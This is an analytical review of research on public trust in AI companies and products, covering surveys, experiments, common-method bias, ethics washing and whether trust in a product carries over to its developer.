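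To find out what companies do, researchers surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems and interviewed ten of them. When asked why they involved stakeholders, 58 per cent chose understanding stakeholders' needs and 48 per cent chose making the system easier to use. Only 14 per cent chose increasing public trust, and those who did ranked it among their least important reasons.

Companies mostly consulted people who might buy or use the product. Of the 37 respondents who expected their system to affect the general public, three had involved the public. Of the 42 who expected it to affect people who would not use it, six had involved such people. The most common methods were testing prototypes and ease of use, which usually happen after the company has decided what the system is for. None of the ten interviewees described choosing a system's purpose together with users or affected people. One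 interviewee had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that managers would act only if bad press threatened the company's figures.

The true situation may be worse, because the researchers advertised the survey as being about stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted people who care about it. Most respondents were men living in Europe.

The survey suggests that the kind of participation that organisations recommend is rare, so few companies can be benefiting from it even if it does raise trust, which the survey did not measure. Scale is also an obstacle, because a company that consults 200 people about a product with ten million users can gain the trust of the other users only if they hear about the consultation and believe that it changed something.

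### How structural equation models work

In much of the research on ethics and trust, people fill in one questionnaire and researchers fit a structural equation model to their answers. The model treats each idea, such as trust, as not directly observable and infers it from the answers to several questions. A question's loading shows how closely its answers follow the underlying idea. The researchers draw arrows between the ideas, and software finds the numbers for the arrows that best reproduce the patterns in the data.

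Suppose the arrow from perceived fairness to trust has a value of 0.4, and the arrow from trust to willingness to use a product has a value of 0.5. The model then estimates that a one-standard-deviation increase in perceived fairness raises willingness to use the product by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 standard deviations through trust.

Buyukbicakci (2025) surveyed 398 university students and IT professionals in Turkey. The study modelled trust in AI systems as depending on transparency, accountability mechanisms and privacy policies, and tested whether privacy policies change the effect of transparency. Because it measured trust in systems, it provides little evidence about trust in the companies behind them.

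The arrows in the model are the researcher's assumptions. If people who consider a company fair also tend to trust it, a model with an arrow from trust to fairness can fit the answers as well as one with the arrow reversed. A good fit shows only that the answers are compatible with the researcher's theory.

### How one questionnaire can create a link

Common-method bias, the tendency of answers on the same form to resemble each other, can be large. Suppose people rate a company's ethics and their trust in it on the same form, and some give high marks on both because they feel warmly about technology. If this attitude has a loading of 0.5 on both scales, and nothing else connects them, the two scores will have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

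With 400 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.16 to 0.34, so the correlation would appear statistically significant. It would also exceed the pooled correlation of 0.196 between explanations and trust. If the loadings were 0.7, the correlation would be 0.49.

Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring the general attitude and adjusting for it. Adjusting for a perfect measure would remove the false correlation. If only 70 per cent of the variation in their measure reflected the real attitude, a correlation of about 0.09 would remain. That would narrowly miss statistical significance in a sample of 400 people, but would look like a firm finding in a sample of 11,000.

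Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues (2026), in *User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries*, show that such an attitude is a real concern. They asked 11,259 AI users to rate their trust in AI in general, in the companies that develop it and in the largest social media companies, each from 1 to 7. A positive attitude to AI predicted trust in AI in all 12 countries and trust in AI companies in all but Ireland. In the United States, an attitude one standard deviation more positive was associated with 0.39 more trust in AI and 0.28 more trust in the companies.

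Cvetkovic and colleagues also found that, in every country they studied, people who said technology had helped them feel close to others had more trust in AI, AI companies and social media companies. They suggest that a sense of belonging fosters trust, but a tendency to agree with whatever a form says would produce the same pattern. That tendency would also weaken any link between trust and scales that contain complaints, such as the statement that new technologies make people do things they don't want to do. The scales on autonomy and competence contain such complaints and rarely predicted trust, which fits this explanation, but feeling close to others may simply matter more.

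Researchers can avoid much of the bias by asking about ethics and trust on different days, comparing trust with an outside record of a company's actions, or randomly assigning people to read different descriptions of the company.

### What experiments have found

In *The context of AI transformation*, Detherage and Connelly (2026) gave people descriptions of a workplace AI tool that randomly varied in whether the tool could explain its decisions, whether those decisions affected people, and how much harm they could do. Participants who read that the tool could explain its decisions tended to see it as more ethical, which made them more likely to recommend it.

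The measure of perceived ethicality covered transparency, privacy, fairness, responsibility and avoiding harm. A tool that explains its decisions may gain a general reputation for ethics from that one feature, even though explaining decisions doesn't protect anyone's data. Random assignment supports the effect of the description, but the same participants rated both the tool's ethics and their willingness to recommend it, so common-method bias may have inflated the link between the two ratings. Participants never used the tool, and the study measured trust in its abilities, not in its maker.

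The Singapore experiment by Prissé and colleagues is more relevant to companies. Using customers' feedback added about 0.83 points to the rating of a company that already envisioned benefits for society. This is the best evidence here that some form of consultation raises trust in a company, but it concerns customers, whom companies already have commercial reasons to consult.

People also value careful handling of their data. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants and asked each to make six choices, each between two hypothetical subscription plans or neither. The plans varied in price, whether company staff reviewed conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

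Zou found that a promise of no human review was worth $11.20 a month to people, the highest value of the three features. People valued such protections more when the task was sensitive. These values come from a statistical model that estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Dividing a feature's effect by the size of the effect of one extra dollar in price gives its dollar value. For example, if the promise had a weight of 0.56 and each extra dollar had a weight of −0.05, the promise would be worth 0.56 ÷ 0.05 = $11.20 a month.

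The estimate of what people would pay for privacy is probably too high, because nobody was spending real money, and only 32 per cent of ChatGPT's users and 18 per cent of Gemini's had any paid plan. Zou also left out the occasions when people chose neither plan. The experiment did not measure whether privacy would make people trust the company more.

Zou's survey suggests one reason why good data practices might not earn much trust. Almost everyone was concerned about privacy, but whether people took steps to protect themselves depended more on what they knew than on how concerned they were. A good policy on training data can't increase trust among people who don't know about it.

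Other surveys ask people what they want. In research by Just Capital, which studies what Americans expect of companies, people's top three priorities were preventing harm, deception and manipulation; keeping humans in charge; and protecting personal data. These can conflict. A company that has staff read conversations to catch dangerous uses may prevent harm but reduce privacy. Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* reports that a large majority of AI users support slowing down AI development and say this would help build trust in the models. These respondents are predicting their own trust, and their predictions might be wrong.

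### Ethics washing

Critics say that published principles win trust without changing what companies do, and they call this ethics washing. *How Can We Know if You are Serious?* (Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, 2025) defines it as signalling a commitment to ethics without acting in ways that sufficiently match the signal. The paper bases its definition on conduct because outsiders cannot observe a company's intentions. By this definition, a company that behaves badly but makes no claims about its ethics is not ethics washing.

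*AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) describes a similar practice, in which companies declare principles without enforceable measures or clear accountability. It lists loss of stakeholder trust among the consequences.

The best-known example is an outside council that Google announced in March 2019 to advise it on applying its AI principles. Google dissolved it nine days later, after people inside and outside the company objected to its membership. The unpaid members would have met four times a year, and Google's developers would have been free to ignore their advice.

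Biddle and colleagues use the case to develop a test of whether an ethics office has any power. They hold that an office has power if it manages uncertainties that affect the rest of the organisation, is hard to replace, and is central to the organisation's work. An office that must approve each model before release would probably pass, while one that only writes an annual report would not. But outsiders can apply the test only if they know how the company works internally, which companies rarely disclose.

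Some evidence suggests that principles alone do little to change conduct. Kallina and colleagues cite research in which awareness of such principles did not affect what practitioners did. It is less clear whether principles increase trust, since the experiments above did not vary whether a company had published any.

The experiment in *AI-washing* (2025) separately varied whether a brand said it used AI and whether it really did, then measured people's attitudes and intention to buy. Exaggerating the use of AI and concealing it did not affect people's moral judgements equally. A similar experiment could vary whether a company publishes ethical principles and whether it follows them.

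Defenders of published commitments reply that these commitments give critics something to enforce. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government. The average score was about 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83.3 per cent and Apple lowest at 13.3 per cent. Without the promises, the researchers would have had no agreed standard for judging the companies. Staff can use written commitments too. Kallina and colleagues cite a study in which employees used guidance documents to persuade managers to support better practices.

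This reply works only for promises that someone can check. Critics can check whether a company kept a promise to "publish the results of safety tests before release", but not whether it "put people first". The White House study recommends commitments that are clearly defined, suited to each company's role and open to public verification. However, its scores carried no penalty, and a low score may do little harm to a company whose customers never see it. Accusations of ethics washing may also discourage specific promises, because a company that promises little is harder to accuse of breaking its word.

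### Trust as a moral relationship

Most of this research treats trust as an attitude that a company can raise or lower. Amugongo and colleagues argue that trust is a moral relationship, in which one side accepts being vulnerable and the other takes on obligations such as honesty, responsiveness and respect. Software cannot take on obligations, so in their view people who use an AI system are in an indirect relationship with those who develop, deploy and regulate it. Calling the software trustworthy can hide who is responsible when it fails.

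One proposal draws on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become who they are through their relationships with others. It recommends long-term collaboration with the communities a system affects, guided by communitarianism, respect for others, integrity and openness about design. It also recommends that developers document whom they consulted and how those people's values shaped the system.

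Trust can be calibrated and still fall short on the relational view. Suppose a clinic introduces an accurate diagnostic program and gives patients no choice about it. The patients may trust its diagnoses exactly as much as its accuracy warrants, but nobody consulted them or promised to answer to them if the program harms them.

In the relational view, people who have suffered surveillance or discrimination may have good reason to distrust an AI company even if its system meets every technical standard. Amugongo and colleagues regard this distrust as a legitimate response to injustice, not a failure that companies should correct. Mehrotra and colleagues similarly conclude from their review that the meaning of trustworthiness depends on who has the power to define it.

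The main difficulty is practical, because a company with hundreds of millions of users cannot have a close relationship with each of them, as a clinic might with the people it serves, and communities disagree among themselves about what they want. Amugongo and colleagues illustrate their principles with cases from healthcare and education but do not test whether the approach leads people to trust developers more.

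Surveys still matter under their view, since Mayer and colleagues also defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, and people's opinions of a company's integrity and benevolence are partly opinions about how it treats them. But before asking whether people's ratings had risen, a company would check whether it had kept its promises, whether complaints had led to changes, and whether the people most affected had any say.

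## Does trust in a product carry over to the company that made it?

People who trust AI products more also tend to trust AI companies more, but researchers do not seem to have shown that raising trust in a product also raises trust in its developer. Most of the experiments on explanations and labels measured attitudes toward the product but not its developer. In a typical example, *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2025) showed 102 people labels for the data security and privacy of invented AI products. Participants rated their trust and anxiety and said how much more they would pay for a better label, but they did not rate the makers. Such results are evidence about trust in developers only to the extent that trust in a product carries over.

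Trust in AI companies is also linked to people's views on AI policy, separately from trust in the technology. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 US adults, chosen to resemble the population. Among people with equal trust in government and in AI technologies, those with one standard deviation more trust in AI companies showed 0.27 standard deviations less support for slowing AI development. A developer that gained trust only for its chatbot might therefore see little change in how much regulation the public wanted.

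### How the two kinds of trust could be linked

Suppose a survey finds that people who trust a voice assistant also trust the firm that makes it. Perhaps the assistant worked well for a year and its users concluded that the firm is competent and careful. If so, anything that raises trust in the assistant, including good explanations, should also raise trust in the firm.

But the users may have trusted the firm first, perhaps because they liked its phones, and trusted the assistant as a result. In that case, explaining the assistant's answers would do little to raise trust in the firm, while openness about the firm could raise trust in the assistant.

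Both kinds of trust could also come from a general warmth towards technology or institutions, with neither affecting the other. The survey would still show a strong link, but raising trust in the assistant would not change trust in the firm.

Researchers can tell these explanations apart in experiments by changing people's opinion of a product and then asking about its maker, or by changing the maker and then asking about the product.

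### Labels that changed trust in products but not in brands

*The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) measured opinions of both product and brand in an experiment with 100 German speakers living in Germany and Austria. Of these, 71 were men and about half had a university degree. They learned that a traffic-light label would show how well a product met the European Commission expert group's seven criteria overall.

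Each participant then saw 16 invented products, eight smart fridges and eight voice assistants. Every product had a picture and its own brand logo with a made-up name. Some had a red, yellow or green label, others had no label, and half had an advertising slogan. After viewing each product for at least four seconds, participants rated how much they trusted it, how acceptable they found it and whether they would use it. Later they said how much more they would pay for a product with a better label. At the end they saw the 16 logos again and rated each from 1 (very negative) to 9 (very positive).

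Trust, acceptance and intention to use all rose with the level on the label, and participants said they would pay more for better-labelled products. Without a label, average trust on a scale from 1 to 5 was 2.54 for the fridges and 2.41 for the voice assistants. A green label raised trust, a yellow one left it about the same and a red one lowered it. Pfeuffer shows these changes in a chart but does not give their averages in the text.

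The evidence that the labels affected trust was very strong. Pfeuffer used Bayes factors, which compare how probable the results are if an effect exists with how probable they are if it does not. For trust in the products, the Bayes factor was about 7 followed by 231 zeros. This makes it almost certain that there was an effect, but it does not mean that the effect was large.

Brands whose fridges had carried a red light were rated about as highly as brands whose fridges had carried a green one. The Bayes factor for the brand ratings was 0.04, so those ratings were about 25 times more probable if the labels had no effect than if they had an effect.

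### How much the result for brands can prove

Participants may not have connected each label with its brand, which could explain the result. If they had, it would have been reasonable for them to think less of a company that sold an untrustworthy fridge. To rate a brand lower, a participant had to remember which of 16 meaningless names had appeared beside a red light, after seeing each name once and then answering questions about prices. Pfeuffer notes that people seldom form such an association from a single pairing, and suggests repeating the experiment with several showings of each product, logo and label.

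The question is also a problem because people asked to rate a logo may rate its design. Even if they rate the company, liking it is different from being willing to depend on it.

The statistics also don't rule out a small effect. Pfeuffer's Bayes factors used standard settings that give considerable weight to large effects, so a low value is stronger evidence against a large change in opinion than against a small one.

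The use of invented brands probably matters less than it seems. Toff and Simon's news experiment also used an invented outlet, which participants saw only once, yet they rated it as less trustworthy when its article carried an AI label. But those participants read one article from one outlet and answered a direct question about whether they trusted it. The AI label also disclosed something the outlet had done, whereas a traffic-light label on a fridge rates the fridge, not its manufacturer.

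Pfeuffer cites marketing research in which changing people's opinion of a product also changed their opinion of the brand. The experiment therefore shows that trust in a product does not always carry over to the company, but it does not rule this out for a company that people know and deal with every day.

Another result from the same experiment supports the idea of a general attitude. People who had said at the start that they trusted AI in general gave the brands higher ratings at the end (a Bayes factor of about 602), even though the logos were meaningless. If people's feelings about AI affect how they rate such logos, those feelings probably also affect their answers about real AI companies.

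### When trust starts with the maker

There is some evidence that people trust a product because of who made it. *eRollin' On Green* (Cech and Wagner, 2019) studied a tool in Vienna that gave people feedback on the environmental effects of electric travel. According to Atf and Lewis, users trusted the tool largely because they believed researchers had made it, rather than a company seeking profit.

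This was action research, in which researchers work alongside the people they study, so the users' good opinion of the researchers may partly reflect that contact. The study also had no comparison group that believed a company had made the tool. Still, the finding fits a global survey by Gillespie and colleagues, cited by Pfeuffer, which found that people trust AI from universities and research institutions more than AI from private companies.

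Both findings concern what Mayer and colleagues called benevolence. Americans doubted AI companies on this point. Bullock and colleagues asked whether respondents trusted the creators of large language models, such as OpenAI, to "put safety over profits". The average answer was 3.19 on a scale where 1 meant "no", 4 meant "not sure" and 7 meant "yes".

Explaining a chatbot's answer does not settle doubts about its maker's motives. If users judge those motives first, the disclosures most likely to help are about the company, such as who can overrule its managers when a launch looks unsafe.

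Distrust of the maker may also change how people respond to its explanations. Bullock and colleagues cite research by Cvetkovich and colleagues in which people who trusted an industry judged information about its companies more favourably. If this applies to AI, the same document will do more for a company people already trust than for one with a poor reputation. Experiments with invented developers, such as the one in Singapore, can't detect this effect.

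### What using AI does to trust in an institution

Experiments on organisations that use AI come closer to the question because they measure trust in the organisation itself. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions*, Collins and Jones (2023) collected 18,758 answers from Americans between July 2020 and April 2021. Each person answered one question about how far they trusted the people in charge of an institution to "do what is best for society". For some, the question described the institution as using AI.

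| Institution | Average trust (1 to 7) | Average trust if it uses AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police precincts | 4.53 | 3.73 | −0.80 |
| Companies | 3.76 | 3.34 | −0.42 |
| Hospitals | 4.38 | 4.02 | −0.36 |
| Government agencies | 3.05 | 3.24 | +0.19 |

Briefly mentioning a technology changed people's trust in the managers who use it. But much of the fall in trust in companies was not specific to AI. Trust in companies fell to 3.53 when the question mentioned smartphone apps, and to 3.29, slightly lower than for AI, when it mentioned training staff to recognise their unconscious biases. Some respondents may have been reacting to any reminder of what companies do.

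The answers also predate ChatGPT and concern deployers. Collins and Jones also asked about research labs that develop AI, but their table of results covers only organisations that use it. Their data are public, so other researchers could calculate the figures for the labs.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) report a preregistered experiment in which 1,198 people in the UK each read three descriptions of how the state might handle tax returns, welfare applications and bail decisions. In some versions, human officials did the work. In others, an AI system did it faster and more consistently, and some of these also described a serious drawback. After each description, participants rated their trust in the government on a seven-point scale.

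Average trust was 3.21 when officials did the work and about half a point higher when AI did it and only the benefits were mentioned. In one of the versions with a drawback, nobody knew how the AI reached its decisions, and its manufacturer refused to disclose the data and rules behind it, citing trade secrets. Average trust in that version was 2.66, about a point lower than in the benefits-only version, or roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation.

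In the experiment by Wuttke and colleagues, the manufacturer's secrecy reduced trust in the government. A public body that buys AI from a secretive developer may therefore lose trust itself, which gives it a reason to demand openness in the contract. Wuttke and colleagues did not ask about trust in the manufacturer, so the experiment can't show whether participants blamed the developer too.

The study also cannot show that secrecy mattered most. The same text mentioned suspicions that the system favoured wealthy taxpayers or treated minorities unfairly, and said that the system gave no reasons for its decisions. Two other versions, one in which the state had become dependent on the AI and one in which citizens could hardly challenge it, lowered trust by about as much. People may trust a government less after reading bad news about it, whatever the news is.

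In the British experiment, a description of one imaginary system changed people's trust in their whole government, whereas a red light on a fridge did not change opinions of the company behind it. The British participants knew the organisation, read at length about its conduct and answered straight away. Developers such as OpenAI are now well known too, so the British result may be a better guide to them than the results for invented brands, although people expect different things of a government and a company.

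### Surveys of real AI companies

Bullock and colleagues found a correlation of 0.67 between their indexes of trust in AI companies and trust in AI technologies, so the two shared about 45 per cent of their variance. The company index combined the question about safety and profits, a general question about trust in companies, and one on whether AI's creators can control it. The technology index covered chatbots, language models, robots and game-playing AI.

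That link is strong, but the same survey suggests that much of it reflects a general readiness to trust. Trust in AI companies had a correlation of 0.68 with answers to a single question on trust in governments, which do not make the chatbots and are often at odds with the companies that do. Among people with equal trust in government, the correlation between trust in the companies and trust in the technologies would fall to about 0.43.

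The true link could be weaker still, because one question about governments is a rough measure of how trusting someone is. It could also be stronger, if people's experience of AI affects their trust in both companies and governments. Bullock and colleagues checked for common-method bias and found that a single factor explained 37 per cent of the variance in the answers, below the usual warning level of 50 per cent, but they acknowledge that this check cannot rule out such bias.

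The survey ran from May to July 2023, and most of its questions concerned AI companies as a group. Pfeuffer mentions Meta and OpenAI as brands whose reputation might affect trust in their products, but leaves the question to future studies. Pollsters have since asked about particular developers, but have not varied how open a company is.

Nobody seems to have followed the same people for several years to see whether their trust in a developer changes with its openness. The Foundation Model Transparency Index could supply the openness data, since its researchers score companies repeatedly. But with 13 companies, the correlation between changes in openness and changes in trust would have to exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant. If the public had opinions on only six of them, it would have to exceed 0.81. Researchers would do better to ask the same people each year how open and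 how trustworthy they find each company, and check whether changes in perceived openness come before changes in perceived trustworthiness. Mayer and Davis's 14-month study of employees shows that such tracking is feasible.

### How much of the effect could reach the company

A rough calculation suggests that explanations might increase trust in a developer only slightly. In the meta-analysis by Atf and Lewis, the correlation between explanations and trust in a system was 0.196. If the correlation between trust in a system and trust in its developer is 0.5, and explanations affect opinions of the developer only through opinions of the system, then the correlation between explanations and trust in the developer is 0.196 × 0.5 = 0.098. Explanations would account for about 1 per cent of the differences in trust in the developer, compared with 4 per cent for trust in the system.

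The table repeats the calculation with other values. The last column assumes two equal groups, one with explanations and one without.

| Correlation between trust in the system and trust in the company | Correlation between explanations and trust in the company | Share of people with explanations who trust the company more than the average person without them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no carry-over) | 0 | 50% |
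| 0.43 (US survey, at equal trust in government) | 0.08 | 57% |
| 0.5 (assumed) | 0.10 | 58% |
| 0.67 (US survey, unadjusted) | 0.13 | 60% |

For trust in the system itself, the last figure would be about 66 per cent.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that explanations affect trust in the company only through the system. Without that assumption, correlations of 0.196 and 0.5 are compatible with a correlation between explanations and trust in the company anywhere from about −0.75 to 0.95.

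The estimate of 0.1 is too high if the link between trust in a product and trust in its maker comes from a person's general tendency to trust. An explanation might make someone trust a loan program more without making them a more trusting person, and their opinion of the lender would then stay the same.

It is too low if people trust a company more simply because it offers explanations. In the Singapore experiment by Prissé and colleagues, telling participants that a company fully explained its technology greatly raised their trust in the company, although they never saw a product. An explanation that exposed a fault could even lower trust in the product while raising trust in the company, if users admired the honesty.

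Small effects are also hard to detect. Researchers need about 200 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, and about 800 for a correlation of 0.1. Many of the experiments on explanations had far fewer participants, so they would probably have missed an effect this small even if they had included a question about the company.
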